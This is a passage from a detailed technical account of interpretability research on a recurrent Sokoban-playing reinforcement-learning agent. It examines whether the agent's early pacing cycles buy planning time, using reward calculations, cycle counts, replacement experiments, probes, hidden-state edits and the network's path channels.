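6.4q − 12(1 − q) > 7p − 12(1 − p),

which simplifies to q/p > 19/18.4, or about 1.03. With the discount factor, the same steps give q/p > 5.385/4.471, or about 1.20. The pause has to multiply the chance of success by at least that much.

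On medium levels, six thinking steps raised the success rate from 76.6% to 81.3%, a factor of 1.06. Pausing for six steps on every medium level would raise the average undiscounted return by about 0.4 points but lower the discounted return, which training maximises, by about 0.5.

A pause lowers the agent's return mainly through the discount factor, not the step penalty. On a level that the agent solves either way, it loses 0.91 discounted points by pausing for six steps, about three quarters of them because the finishing bonus shrinks. As a rule of thumb, each step of a pause has to raise the chance of success by about 3% of its current value to be worthwhile. The measured gain would offset a pause of slightly less than two steps.

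A pause that turns a failure into a success gains 4.47 discounted points, enough to offset the points lost to almost five pauses on levels that the agent would have solved anyway. For every medium level that the network solved only with the pause, it solved about eleven either way, so pausing on every level loses points overall. An agent could still gain by pausing selectively if it could identify a group of levels where that ratio was well below five to one.

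Selectivity matters even more on the levels used in training. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) report in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* that the same network solved 95.4% of unfiltered levels after 100 million training steps and 99.3% at the end. Even a pause that guaranteed success could not multiply those rates by 1.20. Pausing for six steps on every level would therefore have reduced reward through nearly all of training, and only shorter or better-targeted stalls could have increased it.

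The calculation is approximate, with errors in both directions. Counting the box bonuses would raise the discounted bar somewhat, because failed attempts can earn some of them too and a pause delays them. But the network already paces on some levels, where an imposed pause can replace that pacing and so add fewer than six steps.

The original agent's step penalty is also in some doubt, because Guez and colleagues give it as −0.01 and the replication uses −0.1. With the smaller penalty, the undiscounted bar falls from 1.03 to 1.006, so without discounting almost any improvement would justify a pause. The discounted bar hardly changes, falling from 1.204 to 1.201. The smaller figure may be a misprint, because Guez and colleagues say they follow the reward scheme of *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Racanière, Weber and colleagues, 2017), which uses −0.1. If so,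 the original agent had the same penalty as the one in the opening episode. Both agents had a discount factor of 0.97, which Guez and colleagues chose to make training more stable, so the main loss from stalling was a side effect of that choice.

### What purposeful stalls should look like

A trained network need not calculate any of this, because training that reinforces the stalls that pay off could produce roughly the same pattern. If the Sokoban network stalls because the computation is worth its price, its stalls should have these features:

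- They should come early in the level. The network has done the least computation then, so more of it has the best chance of changing the next choice. A stall is also cheapest at that point. One step costs the 0.1 penalty plus 3% of the return still to come, which is about 0.16 points at the start of a 30-step solution and 0.40 just before the last push. This is weak evidence by itself, since a network that was only encoding the board would also idle early.
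- They should come before moves that the agent can't undo. A step in the wrong direction costs two steps, while a wrong push can cost the level. The theory doesn't determine whether the agent should pause at its starting square or beside the box, because either gives the network the same amount of computation.
- They should be more common on harder levels, up to a point. With the discount factor, a six-step pause can't pay if the agent already has more than about an 83% chance of solving the level. It can't pay on a level that the network would fail however long it computed, either.
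- They should shrink when thinking is free. If the experimenter imposes thinking steps at the start, the network has already done the most useful computation, and further steps have less chance of changing its choice.
- They should move to whichever idle action is cheapest. An agent that paces only to gain time should switch to a no-op if the no-op costs less than a move. Cheaper idling might also lengthen the stalls, but probably not by much. Halving the penalty for a no-op from 0.1 to 0.05 cuts the full price of an idle step at the start of the level by less than a third, because the cost of delay remains.

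Taufeeque and colleagues tested the last of these by training agents with a cheaper no-op.

Stalls on locked levels, which can no longer be solved, are an exception. The agent receives the step penalty until time runs out whatever it does, so walking in circles adds no penalty and need not serve any purpose. Taufeeque and colleagues observed their network circling until the time limit on such levels. Counting those steps would mix idling that adds no penalty with the stalls that the theory is about.

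## Counting the stalls, replacing them and changing their price

A few replays can't show whether the Sokoban network stalls as the penalty calculation predicts, because anyone who expects an agent to think will see thought even in aimless movement. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore counted the network's cycles over tens of thousands of levels, then ran experiments that replaced the stalls or changed the penalty for idling.

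### Finding cycles in a record of play

A cycle starts and ends in the same state, which in Sokoban consists of the player's square and the squares of the four boxes, since the walls and targets never move. For a program, finding the cycles in a finished episode takes four operations:

1. Write down the state after every step.
2. Compare each state with the earlier ones. When two match, the steps between them form a cycle, and the number of steps is its length, N.
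3. Merge cycles that overlap in time, so that one bout of wandering counts once.
4. Drop the cycles that come after the agent has placed its last box or locked the level.

Suppose the player starts on square P, walks to Q and then R, turns around, and walks back through Q to P without moving a box. The program finds a cycle from Q to Q inside a longer one from P to P, and merges them into one cycle of length 4. The comparison does not include the network's hidden state, which has usually changed by the time the player gets back.

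A walk that returns to its starting square has an even number of steps, because every step left needs a step right and every step up needs a step down. The shortest loop is therefore one step away and one step back, which gives DRC(3,3) 18 more layers of computation. To idle for an odd number of steps, the agent has to walk into something it can't move.

Merging overlapping loops can produce a stretch that is not a cycle. In the opening episode, the loop from y to y overlaps the loop from z to z, so merging them gives one stretch that begins on y and ends on z. This hardly affects a count, but it matters when researchers replace the stretch with a pause, because an agent that pauses on y does not end up on z.

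The program also finds some loops that aren't pacing. In one training level, the network pushes a box onto a target, takes it off, puts a different box there, and keeps swapping the two. The board returns to earlier states, but the agent is undoing its own work and shows no sign of stalling to gain time.

The fourth operation discards stalls that come after the agent places its last box, to remove idle steps on levels it has already made unsolvable. An episode ends as soon as all four boxes are on targets, so these stalls occur only on levels the agent fails to solve. The last placement is easy to find in a record, but recognising an unsolvable level can be much harder because it means proving that no solution exists. The network failed on about 11,700 of the 50,000 medium levels, and if it had circled for 50 steps at the end of each, it would have added more than half a million idle steps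 that could not have helped it. The rule also discards some stalls that might have had a purpose, such as when the agent pauses to work out its fourth box and then pushes it into a corner.

### How often the network paces, and when

Taufeeque and colleagues found 13,702 cycles, after merging, on the 50,000 medium validation levels. Some levels may contain several cycles, so the network looped on at most about 27% of them. In their later analysis of the weights, they wrote that the network "often pauses for a few steps before acting", but "often" overstates that frequency. The low rate is consistent with the effect of pausing on discounted reward, since an agent that paused on every medium level would lose more than it gained.

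Most cycles start within the first five steps of the level. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues report in *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans* that the median cycle starts at step 4, while the mean start is 8.3 because a minority begin much later. If the network started cycles at random moments in a 30-step solution, the median would be around step 15.

Some of the early concentration may come from the layout of the game. A loop that touches no box has to happen while the agent is walking without pushing, and the agent may walk more before it reaches its first box than between later pushes. This could make the median earlier, though probably not by enough to move it from 15 to 4.

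The cycles' early start also indicates that the count leaves out the circling on ruined levels. If each of the 11,700 failures had contributed even one late cycle, most of the 13,702 cycles would have started late.

The early timing fits stalling for the sake of planning, but it fits a network that is only encoding the board equally well.

### Supplying the time in advance

The researchers then imposed the same pause as Guez and colleagues, but counted cycles instead of measuring success. They gave the network a number of thinking steps before its first move, then added up the cycles in the first five steps of play over all the medium levels. Six thinking steps removed about 75% of these cycles.

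Runs with and without the pause have the same opening picture, weights and player's square, and differ only in the hidden state, which the network has updated six more times after the pause. A rule that maps the opening picture straight to "walk in a circle" would produce just as many loops after the pause, so it cannot explain why some disappeared. The result also makes it unlikely that the network walks around to see the player on different squares, since the image stays the same during the thinking steps.

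A habit tied to the age of the hidden state is harder to rule out. During training, the network may have learned that pushing a box in its first few steps tends to go badly and that wandering until its hidden state settles works better. Six thinking steps would also end that waiting period.

About a quarter of the early cycles still occurred with the pause. Some may be on levels where a six-step pause is too short, and others may be unrelated to computation, as when the agent wavers between two equally short routes. The count also covers only five steps, so a cycle that the pause delayed until step 6 would be counted as removed.

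Taufeeque and colleagues repeated the test on the smaller DRC(1,1), which also loops at the start of levels. Thinking steps removed just over 60% of its cycles. If the loops are for computing, we would expect a smaller reduction than for DRC(3,3), because six thinking steps give DRC(1,1) only 6 extra layers of sequential computation, against 54 for DRC(3,3). But DRC(1,1) is also a much weaker player, so it may make more aimless loops, which extra thinking time would not remove.

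DRC(1,1) is useful mainly because it shows that pacing does not require three layers or three ticks. Its numbers deserve less weight than those of DRC(3,3), because the researchers matched the original learning curves for DRC(3,3) and the ResNet but not for DRC(1,1).

### Swapping a single cycle for thinking steps

Pausing at the start of every level gives the network thinking steps whether or not it was going to pace. In a more precise experiment, the researchers put the thinking steps where the pacing would have been. They let the network play normally and recorded the start and length of each cycle. Then they made it take N thinking steps just before it would have started a cycle of length N, let it play on, and compared the two games from that point.

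Both versions give the network the same amount of computation, 36 layers for a four-step cycle. For an ordinary closed loop, both also leave the player and the boxes in the same places. The only difference is in the images the network receives, which show the player moving round the loop during pacing and standing still during the thinking steps. If a loop helps only by taking up time, the two games should continue in the same way.

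The two games had identical states for at least 30 steps on at least 60% of the levels. This is a strict standard, because a single step taken in a different order counts as a difference. Thirty steps is about the length of a full solution, so the agreement often covers the rest of the game. If the two games were equally likely to diverge at any step, 60% agreement after 30 steps would mean that their moves matched about 98% of the time.

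The match is good evidence that the movement in the loops achieves nothing, since the agent usually went on to act the same way without visiting the squares on them.

It is less clear whether the network needed the N steps of computation. Many levels have one sensible way to continue, and a network that had already chosen it might follow it with or without a loop or pause first. On half of the medium levels, the network got exactly the same return with six thinking steps as with none, so much of its play is insensitive to extra time. A useful comparison would replace each cycle with a single thinking step, however long the cycle was. If one step restored the original path as often as N steps do, the length of a stall would be weak evidence of how much computation the network needed, and any small disturbance to the hidden state might be enough to break a loop.

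On up to 40% of the levels, the games parted within 30 steps. There are several harmless ways for this to happen:

- The network may have had two equally good solutions and taken the other one.
- If it drew its moves at random, the games could part by chance even with identical hidden states.
- A merged stretch like the one from y to z leaves the player on a different square from the pause, so the games differ from the outset whatever the network has computed.

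The divergence could also mean that standing still is not a perfect substitute for walking. The network's hidden state contains traces of several different pictures after a loop but of only one after a pause. The 60% figure is consistent with both this explanation and the harmless ones. The win rate in the diverging games would be more informative.

The researchers also checked whether the network went back to pacing after the swap. They looked at the N steps after each N-step cycle and at the N steps after the N thinking steps that replaced it in the other version.

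| What came just before | Cases with no cycle in the following N steps |
|---|---|
| The network's own N-step cycle | 98.8% |
| N thinking steps in its place | 82.4% |
| Neither | 0%, because the experimenters chose moments when a cycle was about to start |

After the thinking steps, no new cycle started within the next N steps in 82.39% of cases. In the other 17.61%, about 2,400 of the 13,702 cases, the network began to loop again.

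The right baseline for the 82.4% lies somewhere between 0% and 98.8%. The 98.8% is partly a product of the counting method, because if the agent had kept looping, the program would have merged the new loop into the old one and recorded a longer cycle. The 0% is exact if the network always takes its most probable move. If it samples its moves instead, some of those cycles would have failed to appear on a second run even without a pause, and the true baseline would be higher.

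In a blog post, Taufeeque and colleagues interpreted the figure more strongly, writing that 82.39% of cycles "disappeared" and that this "confirms that the network uses these cycles to formulate a plan". But they checked only as many steps as the original cycle had lasted. After replacing a two-step cycle, they looked at two steps, so a network that began to pace on the third would count as having stopped. The absence of a cycle also doesn't show what the network was computing.

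### A network that cannot gain by pacing

The loops could also be mistakes that training had not yet removed. Judging this requires a network for which pacing is useless, because any loops it makes would indicate how much accidental cycling to expect.

The feed-forward ResNet that Taufeeque and colleagues trained for comparison meets the requirement because it keeps no information from one step to the next. They trained it for the same 2 billion steps on the same levels, with settings they had tuned for both kinds of network. They report that it almost never makes cycles, and conclude that this much training is enough to remove seriously harmful cycles and probably moderately harmful ones.

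The first half of that conclusion is safe, but the second is weaker, because the same loop hurts the ResNet far more than the DRC. On a level with a 30-step solution, a two-step loop at the start lowers the DRC's discounted return by about 0.32 points, ignoring the bonuses for single boxes. If the ResNet always takes its most probable move, it will repeat the loop until time runs out and lose the level, which lowers its return by about 5.4 points, or 17 times as much. Training therefore penalized looping far more heavily in the ResNet, and it might have removed loops there while leaving them in the DRC, where they do little harm.

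The finding presumably describes levels that could still be solved. The ResNet failed 40.6% of the medium levels, and an agent on a board that can no longer be solved would probably have to repeat itself to fill the rest of a 120-step episode.

A closer control would be a DRC that resets its hidden state before every step, in training and in play. It would share the pacing network's board-shaped layers and lack only the memory that makes pacing useful. Like the ResNet, however, it would face a heavy penalty for looping, so researchers would still have to vary the penalty for idling to learn how well training removes loops that lose only a few tenths of a point.

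### Making it cheaper to stand still

To vary that penalty, Taufeeque and colleagues trained new DRC(3,3) networks with a no-op as a fifth action. The penalty for a move stayed at 0.1, and the penalty for the no-op was 0.05, 0.07, 0.09 or 0.1. They trained three networks at each no-op penalty, starting from different random weights, for 800 million steps each, 40% of the original training.

Including the loss from delay, the agent loses the following number of discounted points by idling for one step at the start of a level with a 30-step solution.

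| Penalty for a no-op | Whole cost of the idle step | Saving compared with a move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.164 | none |
| 0.09 | 0.154 | 6% |
| 0.07 | 0.134 | 18% |
| 0.05 | 0.114 | 30% |

The networks used more no-ops as the penalty for them fell, but the total number of steps they spent in cycles stayed about constant. That total includes no-ops, because a no-op leaves the state unchanged and so counts as a cycle of one step. The networks must therefore have walked in circles less.

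An agent that loops because it needs a certain amount of time has a reason to stand still instead when standing still is penalized less, but an agent that loops because it is lost or keeps changing its mind about a route does not. Of all the tests on these networks, this one bears most directly on why the agent stalls, because the researchers changed the reward for stalling during training and the form of the stalls changed with it. The replacement experiments only disturbed a network that had finished learning.

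On a locked level, the best the agent can do is lose as few points as possible until time runs out. With 90 steps left, standing still loses 9 points at the full penalty and 4.5 at half the penalty, so even an agent that never plans would learn to choose the no-op when its penalty is halved. Without the rule about late cycles, those steps alone could have produced most of the rise in no-ops.

An agent that cared only about the time penalty would have switched entirely to no-ops as soon as they were penalized less than moves. No-op use rose more gradually, which the training method helps explain. A difference of 0.01 per step is small compared with the ordinary variation in returns between levels, so the algorithm gets only a weak signal to prefer no-ops. The algorithm also gives the network a small bonus for spreading probability over several actions, which discourages a complete switch.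 Some of the remaining loops may be real indecision, which a smaller no-op penalty would not affect.

The steady total is harder to interpret. It suggests that the networks needed a roughly fixed amount of idle time and took it in whichever form was penalized least. But the reductions in penalty were too small to lengthen the stalls by much, and with three networks at each penalty, differences between networks could hide a small increase. A network that idles until it has encoded the board would also need a fixed amount of time, because the penalty for a no-op doesn't affect how long the encoding takes.

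These networks' success rates ranged from 60% to 70%. The original network solved 66.6% of medium levels after 500 million training steps and 70.4% after a billion, so it would have solved about 69% at 800 million. The best of the new figures are normal for that amount of training, but the worst are about nine points lower. Under the stalling hypothesis, agents that took the same amount of idle time in a form that was penalized less should have played about as well as before.

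The extra action might be responsible for the loss for reasons that have little to do with planning. An agent that stands still for a whole 120-step episode loses 12 points at the full penalty and 6 at half. Early in training, when the network can't solve levels and often pushes boxes off targets by accident, doing nothing may be the most rewarding habit it can find, and it would have to unlearn that habit later. The difference could also be noise. Taufeeque and colleagues describe their training as much less stable than the original, with large swings over time, and three runs per penalty are few for detecting a change of this size. Until someone explains the loss, it remains possible that the smaller no-op penalty changed more about these agents than how they stall.

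The twelve retrained networks make it unlikely that pacing is an accident of one training run. The replacement figures are less secure on this point because they describe a single DRC(3,3) that the researchers picked from several. Taufeeque and colleagues later found the same kind of planning machinery in four other networks they had trained independently, but they examined the weights and internal signals and did not count stalls again.

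All these networks belong to one family, were trained with the same algorithm and discount factor, and play one game. Sokoban is also unusually well suited to stalling, because nothing else moves while the agent stalls. In a game with moving opponents, an agent could loop to dodge or to wait for an opening, and the board would have changed by the time it returned. The program would then find few exact returns to an earlier state, and researchers could not replace a loop with thinking steps without changing what the agent faced next.

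## Looking inside the network while it stalls

The experiments on replacing stalls and changing the penalty for them suggest that the Sokoban network stalls to gain time, but they can't show whether it uses that time to plan or only to encode the board. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a plan in the hidden state. They reasoned that if the network stalls to plan, its plan should be poor when a cycle begins and improve faster during the cycle than at other times.

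### Reading a plan from the hidden state

A *probe* is a simple model that researchers train to read one feature from a network's activations, the numbers the network computes as it runs. The most useful probe for Sokoban reads one square of the board at a time. It uses weighted sums of the 192 numbers that the hidden state holds for that square to score five answers: the next box to leave the square will move up, down, left or right, or no box will leave it again. The answer with the highest score is the probe's reading. Together, the readings for all the squares make a map of arrows leading from boxes to targets, which the researchers treat as the network's plan.

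They let the network play levels to the end, recorded which way it pushed a box off each square, and trained the probe to predict those pushes from the hidden state at earlier steps. The probe only computes a weighted sum, which is too simple to solve a Sokoban level, so if it predicts well, the network must have already worked out most of the answer. Bush and colleagues checked this on their own agent by training similar probes on the picture of the board instead of the hidden state, and those probes did far worse.

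Plain accuracy would be a misleading score, because no box ever leaves most squares and a probe that always answered "no box" would usually be right. The researchers use the *F1 score* instead. Suppose the network will push boxes off 20 squares, and the probe draws 16 arrows, 12 of them correct. Its *precision*, the share of its arrows that are correct, is 12/16, or 75%. Its *recall*, the share of the real pushes that it found, is 12/20, or 60%. The F1 score combines the two:

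F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which is 67% in this example. With several possible answers, researchers compute the score by treating each answer as its own yes-or-no question.

The box-direction probe reached an F1 of 86.4% on hard levels. It also predicted at least 90% of the box moves the network would make 50 steps later.

The score measures how well the plan matches what the network later does, not whether the plan solves the level. A network that planned a push that ruins the level could still score 100%. The researchers also left the first five steps of every episode out of the probe's training data, because the plan is still forming then. Most cycles begin in those steps, so a low score there could mean either that the plan is poor or that the probe is unreliable on steps it wasn't trained on.

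### Editing the plan to see whether the network uses it

A probe can find information that the network never uses. To test for this, Taufeeque and colleagues edited the hidden state so that the probe would read a different direction for a box, then checked whether the network pushed the box that way. If h is the list of activations at a square and p is the probe's list of weights for the new direction, the edited activations are

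h′ = h + (p / ‖p‖²) × max(0, α − h·p).

The edit is the smallest change that raises the score for the new direction to a chosen level, α. It also sets the scores of the other answers to zero. If α is too low, the edit has no effect, and if α is too high, the network starts to move at random, so the researchers tried several values for each probe and kept the best.

| What the probe reads | F1 score | Edits that worked, on average | Cases where at least one alternative worked |
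|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box the agent will move next | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target it will fill next | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The box-direction plan is the only one with a large effect on the network's behaviour. The probe for the next box is fairly accurate, but edits based on it almost never change which box comes next.

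The researchers added the last column because the network often ignored edits that would have pushed a box into an obvious dead end. They tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked. But three tries will succeed more often than one whatever caused the failures. If each try had an independent 49.3% chance, at least one would work 87% of the time, slightly more than the measured 82.5%. The same calculation gives about 20%, 16% and 13% for the other three probes, close to the table's figures. So 49.3% is the better summary of how reliably an edit works, and 82.5% is little evidence that dead ends explain the failures.

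Bush and colleagues steered their agent over whole episodes by editing its hidden state. They built 200 levels with a short and a long route to the boxes, and 200 with a short and a long route for pushing the last box. The agent normally takes the short route. The edits marked that route as unused and pointed the agent or the box towards the long one. When the researchers edited the third layer, the agent walked the long route in 98.8% of cases and pushed the box along the long route in 80.6%. Random edits of similar size had the same effect in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases. For boxes, the gap was smaller at the first layer, where the targeted edits worked in 56.2% of cases and random ones in 31.5%.

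The network revises its plan as it plays, which it would have to do for a stall to be useful. In one nearly empty level, Taufeeque and colleagues steered a box along a roundabout route for four steps and then stopped editing. The network computed a shorter route and followed it instead.

### The plan when a cycle begins, and while it lasts

Plans tend to be worse early in a level, which is also when cycles occur. Comparing cycle steps with all other steps would therefore make plans look worse during cycles even if cycling had nothing to do with plan quality. So Taufeeque and colleagues matched each cycle step with a non-cycle step taken at the same time in a random episode.

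| | Cycle steps | Matched non-cycle steps |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score at the start, hard levels | 51.13% (±1.52) | 68.13% (±1.45) |
| Gain in F1 per step, hard levels | 0.96 points (±0.15) | 0.60 points (±0.15) |
| Growth of the plan per step, hard levels | 2.03 squares | 1.37 squares |
| Gain in F1 per step, medium levels | 1.40 points (±0.06) | 0.84 points (±0.04) |

The first row is the best evidence in the table. When the agent is about to loop, its plan predicts its later pushes 17 points worse than other plans do at the same moment in a level. This is evidence against the explanation left open in the last section, that the network has merely learned to wander until its hidden state reaches a certain age, because that habit would start loops whether the plan was good or bad.

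The difference does not show that the poor plan causes the loop. The score depends on what the network does later, so a network that wavers between two routes will score badly beforehand, and it may also walk back and forth. Hard levels could also produce both weak plans and aimless moves.

The gains per step are hard to compare directly because a plan that starts at 51% has more room to improve than one that starts at 68%. On hard levels, the network closes about 2% of the remaining distance to a perfect score per step in both cases (0.96 out of 48.87 points and 0.60 out of 31.87). It doesn't seem to compute differently or faster during a stall. The stalling hypothesis could still be right, because a stall could help just by giving the network more ordinary computation before an important push.

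Pushes also complicate the growth figures. In an ordinary loop, no box moves, so the plan loses no squares. Matched non-cycle steps can include pushes, and each push removes a completed square from the plan. If the network added squares at the same rate in both cases, pushes on two thirds of the matched steps would produce the gap of 0.66 squares. The true share is probably lower this early in a level, but some of the gap must come from pushes. Comparing loops with steps in which the agent walks without pushing would remove the problem.

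The gains are also small. At 0.96 points per step, a four-step loop would lift a plan from about 51% to 55%, well below the 68% of the matched steps. The average may combine a few loops that greatly improve the plan with many that barely change it. Taufeeque and colleagues note that the distributions of gains overlap, so in some cycles the plan improves no more than elsewhere, and they suspect that some of those cycles are accidental.

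Imposed thinking steps give a cleaner result because the experimenter chooses when they happen. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the plan they read from the network became longer and more accurate as the network repeatedly processed the same opening picture, even between the three ticks of a single step. Bush and colleagues held their agent still for five steps in 1,000 episodes and found that the plan's F1 score rose in all three layers over the 15 extra ticks.

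The feed-forward ResNet is a useful control for these measurements. If the DRC's score rose only because levels become simpler as boxes reach their targets, the ResNet's score should rise too, but its plan does not get better as the episode goes on. A probe on the activations of all the ResNet's layers predicted its future box moves with an F1 of 84.5%. The network builds the whole plan within a single step, layer by layer, with most of the improvement in the first four of its nine blocks.

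The ResNet also shows that finding a plan inside a network is not evidence about its stalls. It has a plan of similar quality and almost never loops. (The two F1 scores aren't directly comparable, because the researchers tested the ResNet's probe on medium levels and the DRC's on hard ones.)

### How extra ticks make a longer plan

The probes show that the plan improves but not how. *Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), later published as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, partly explains how by examining the weights.

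Each of the network's three layers has 32 *channels*. A channel holds one number per square, so researchers can draw it as a map of the board. After inspecting all 96, they labelled 59 as *path channels*, because these hold the routes of boxes and of the agent. A high value in a "box-down" channel means a box on that square will move down. A route is a chain of neighbouring squares with high values, each pointing to the next. The other 37 mark things such as the targets or the next move, or have no clear meaning.

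Two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions at different times. The network handles this with separate channels for moves in roughly the next ten steps and for moves 10 to 50 steps ahead. It stores the later move in a long-term channel and transfers it to a short-term one after pushing the earlier box through.

The network builds routes with its *kernels*, the small grids of weights with which a convolutional layer computes each square's new value from its neighbours:

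- *Starting.* The kernels that read the picture mark a few squares leading away from each box and a few leading into each target.
- *Extending.* Other kernels copy a high value to the next square in the same direction, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Weaker kernels let a route turn by passing the value to a channel for another direction. Routes therefore tend to run straight until something blocks them.
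- *Pruning.* Walls and other obstacles add negative values, which stop a route from growing. The extension kernels also carry the negative values back along the route and weaken it.
- *Choosing.* At each square, the short-term channels for different directions suppress one another, and the strongest soon silences the rest. The researchers call this *winner-takes-all*.

These kernels explain why more steps mean longer plans. Each kernel covers three by three squares, so each layer can extend a route by one square. With three layers per tick, a plan can grow up to three squares per tick, or nine per step, from each end. On a 20 by 20 board, the routes had reached 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target by the fourth tick.

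At that speed, a plan could extend across the usual 8 by 8 playing area within a step or two, so distance alone can't explain why the network gains most from six thinking steps. It probably needs much of that time to abandon routes that fail and to settle conflicts between boxes.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested their labels by editing the channels directly. Edits to the box channels changed the agent's move as intended in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for the earlier probe. For both figures, a case counted as a success if any alternative direction worked.

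Another experiment measured how much the network relies on a plan built up over several steps. The researchers replaced the values in a group of channels with those the network would have computed from the previous picture alone, starting with a blank hidden state. This keeps what the network computed in the latest step and erases everything older.

| Channels that lost their older contents | Fall in success on medium levels |
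|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels picked at random | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

So most of the useful information in the network's memory is about routes. If memory mattered mainly because the network needs several steps to encode the board, erasing the channels that mark targets and boxes should have done more damage. The researchers did not run this erasure test on stalls. Erasing the path channels at the end of a loop would show whether the network loses what it gained by walking the loop.

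### Two levels, tick by tick

In one level that Taufeeque and colleagues traced, a box can reach its target equally well by going down and then right or right and then down. The plan develops as follows, with ticks counted from the start of the level.

1. By tick 2, parts of both routes are visible, because the kernels that read the picture have marked squares near the box and the target. On the box's own square, "down" and "right" are about equally strong.
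2. After tick 3, the first step ends and the network has to output a move. It has not yet settled which way the box should go.
3. The routes keep growing until tick 8, in straight lines and around corners, and stop where they reach the target or an obstacle.
4. At tick 6, the end of the second step, "down" wins on the box's square. The "down" channels reinforce themselves slightly more than the "right" channels do, which breaks the tie.

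When the researchers removed the kernels through which the two directions suppress each other, both routes stayed active.

If the agent had started next to this box, it would have had to push before its plan was settled, unless it first walked a two-step loop to gain six more ticks. Waiting wouldn't help here, though, because both routes work.

Waiting matters more in their other example, on a 20 by 20 board, where the obvious route is a dead end. The plan grows backwards from the target and reaches a junction where it can go straight or turn. The kernels for straight lines are stronger, so it goes straight, turns when it meets a wall, and runs into another wall in the sixth step. That second wall produces a strong negative value, which travels back along the route to the junction and weakens the straight option. The turn becomes the stronger option, and by the tenth step the route from the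 target has joined the one from the box.

The network thus needed about four steps, or 12 ticks, to recover from the dead end, which is the time a four-step loop would provide. When the researchers changed the negative value at the wall to a positive one, the network kept the failed route and planned to push the box through the wall. They repeated this edit on 512 levels, at moments when a planned move had suddenly weakened next to a negative square. The edit prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases for the long-term channels and 48.9% for the short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to negative values having other uses in the short-term channels, such as competition between directions.

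The researchers built such levels to isolate the mechanisms, so neither trace comes from a recorded stall. The traces show that a few extra steps are enough to repair a plan, and an agent that pushed a box before the repair could make the level unsolvable.

### Signals that the researchers looked for and did not find

If the network stalls on purpose, it might keep track of whether it is stalling. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to predict from the hidden state whether the agent was in a cycle. The probe reached an F1 of only 31.0%. Always guessing "yes" would score 12.8%, because only about 7% of steps belong to cycles. The researchers conclude that the network probably does not represent whether it is in a cycle.

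This is weak evidence either way. The score is more than twice the baseline, and the training data again left out the first five steps of each episode, where most cycles start, so the probe learned mainly from the unusual cycles that start later.

A stall can be useful without such a signal. The agent could loop because the network doesn't yet favor any move strongly enough to break the cycle, and stop looping once it does. However, the analysis of the weights traces a plan from the picture to the move but doesn't show what starts a loop, so the link between poor plans and stalls is only a correlation so far. Researchers could test whether poor plans cause stalls by writing a finished plan into the hidden state just before a cycle and checking whether the agent still loops.

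The researchers also looked for a place where the network rates competing plans. A probe covering the whole board explained 97.7% to 99.7% of the variation in the network's estimate of its return. That probe may only have been counting the squares the agent was going to step on, since the number of remaining steps nearly determines the return. Probes limited to one square at a time explained 41.0% to 79.2%. The researchers inspected the outputs of these single-square probes for separate values of different plans and found none.

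### Whether the network searches

A network can benefit from stalling even if it doesn't search, because extending and repairing a single plan also takes ticks. The researchers who have looked inside the network disagree about whether it searches, which matters for the stronger claim that it is a mesa-optimizer.

In their first study, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded with low confidence that the network does not search. They had seen it change its plan, as in a level where the probe first showed one box going down and right and later showed a different route. But they found no evidence that it held competing plans at the same time or assigned a value to each plan. The number of thinking steps a level needed was also barely related to the work A\* had to do. This evidence all rests on things they failed to find, and they allowed that the network might search in a way their tests missed.

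Bush and colleagues describe the algorithm as resembling a parallel bidirectional search, which extends several routes at once from both the boxes and the targets. They base this on maps of the probe's readings during the first ticks and steps of selected levels. In one level, the agent drops an obvious but blocked route and forms a longer one, and in another it assigns a box to a different target. They call this evidence qualitative. Their interventions provide stronger evidence, but only that the plan controls the moves, which would also be true of a network that refined one plan and never compared two.

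In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque and colleagues make the strongest of the three claims, that they have found a mesa-optimizer with an internal planning process and a learned value function. Their evidence is the best kind, because they can identify the weights that extend, prune and choose between routes and disable them one at a time. In their account, the strength of a route's activations is its value, because that strength determines which route survives. If so, the earlier probes for value may have found nothing because the network has no separate rating.

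It is debatable whether this strength evaluates anything. In one test, the researchers started the network with two half-built routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer one, whose straight stretches had built up more activation. When the researchers left the longer route three squares short, the network chose the shorter one. It favours the route that connects first, and usually picks short routes only because they connect sooner. The value in the path channels doesn't depend on length, even though training included a step penalty. Taufeeque and colleagues consider this mismatch benign. It also means that the network doesn't rank plans by their predicted return, which the researchers' first study had required for a process to count as search.

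Taufeeque and colleagues have since described the result more cautiously in places. In slides for their 2026 conference talk, they list "sort of a value function" among their findings, though they still call the network a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer. They use the phrase "planning-like algorithm" in the abstract of the published paper.

They had already called the network a mesa-optimizer in their 2024 blog post, before anyone had examined its weights. A reader objected there that the extra time might only let the network extract more complex features, as a deeper feed-forward network would, and that the definition by Hubinger and colleagues requires search. The path channels show that the extra ticks lengthen and repair routes, which partly answers the objection. But the ResNet builds a plan through depth alone, so feature extraction and planning can't be cleanly separated.

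Steady improvement over many passes does not imply search either. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a maze-solving network from the work that led to the Sokoban project. The network fills in dead ends until only the solution is left, which takes more passes on a larger maze but never involves comparing routes.

The Sokoban network does more than this, because its routes compete. But the competition is only between directions on a single square, and the network plans for each box separately, without representing the whole board as it would look several pushes ahead. Many Sokoban levels are hard because the boxes must move in a particular order, and six thinking steps corrected that order in the rescued level described earlier. Taufeeque and colleagues say they cannot explain how the network switches between boxes. They explain how extra time improves a route,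 but not how it improves the order of the boxes.

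## Ruling out other causes of early idling

The Sokoban network's plans improve during its loops, but they also improve at other times, so the improvement does not show why any particular loop began. Agents also idle for reasons unrelated to planning, and some of these reasons produce play that looks just like stalling to think. Two of the reasons that do so affect the Sokoban network.

### Wavering between equal routes

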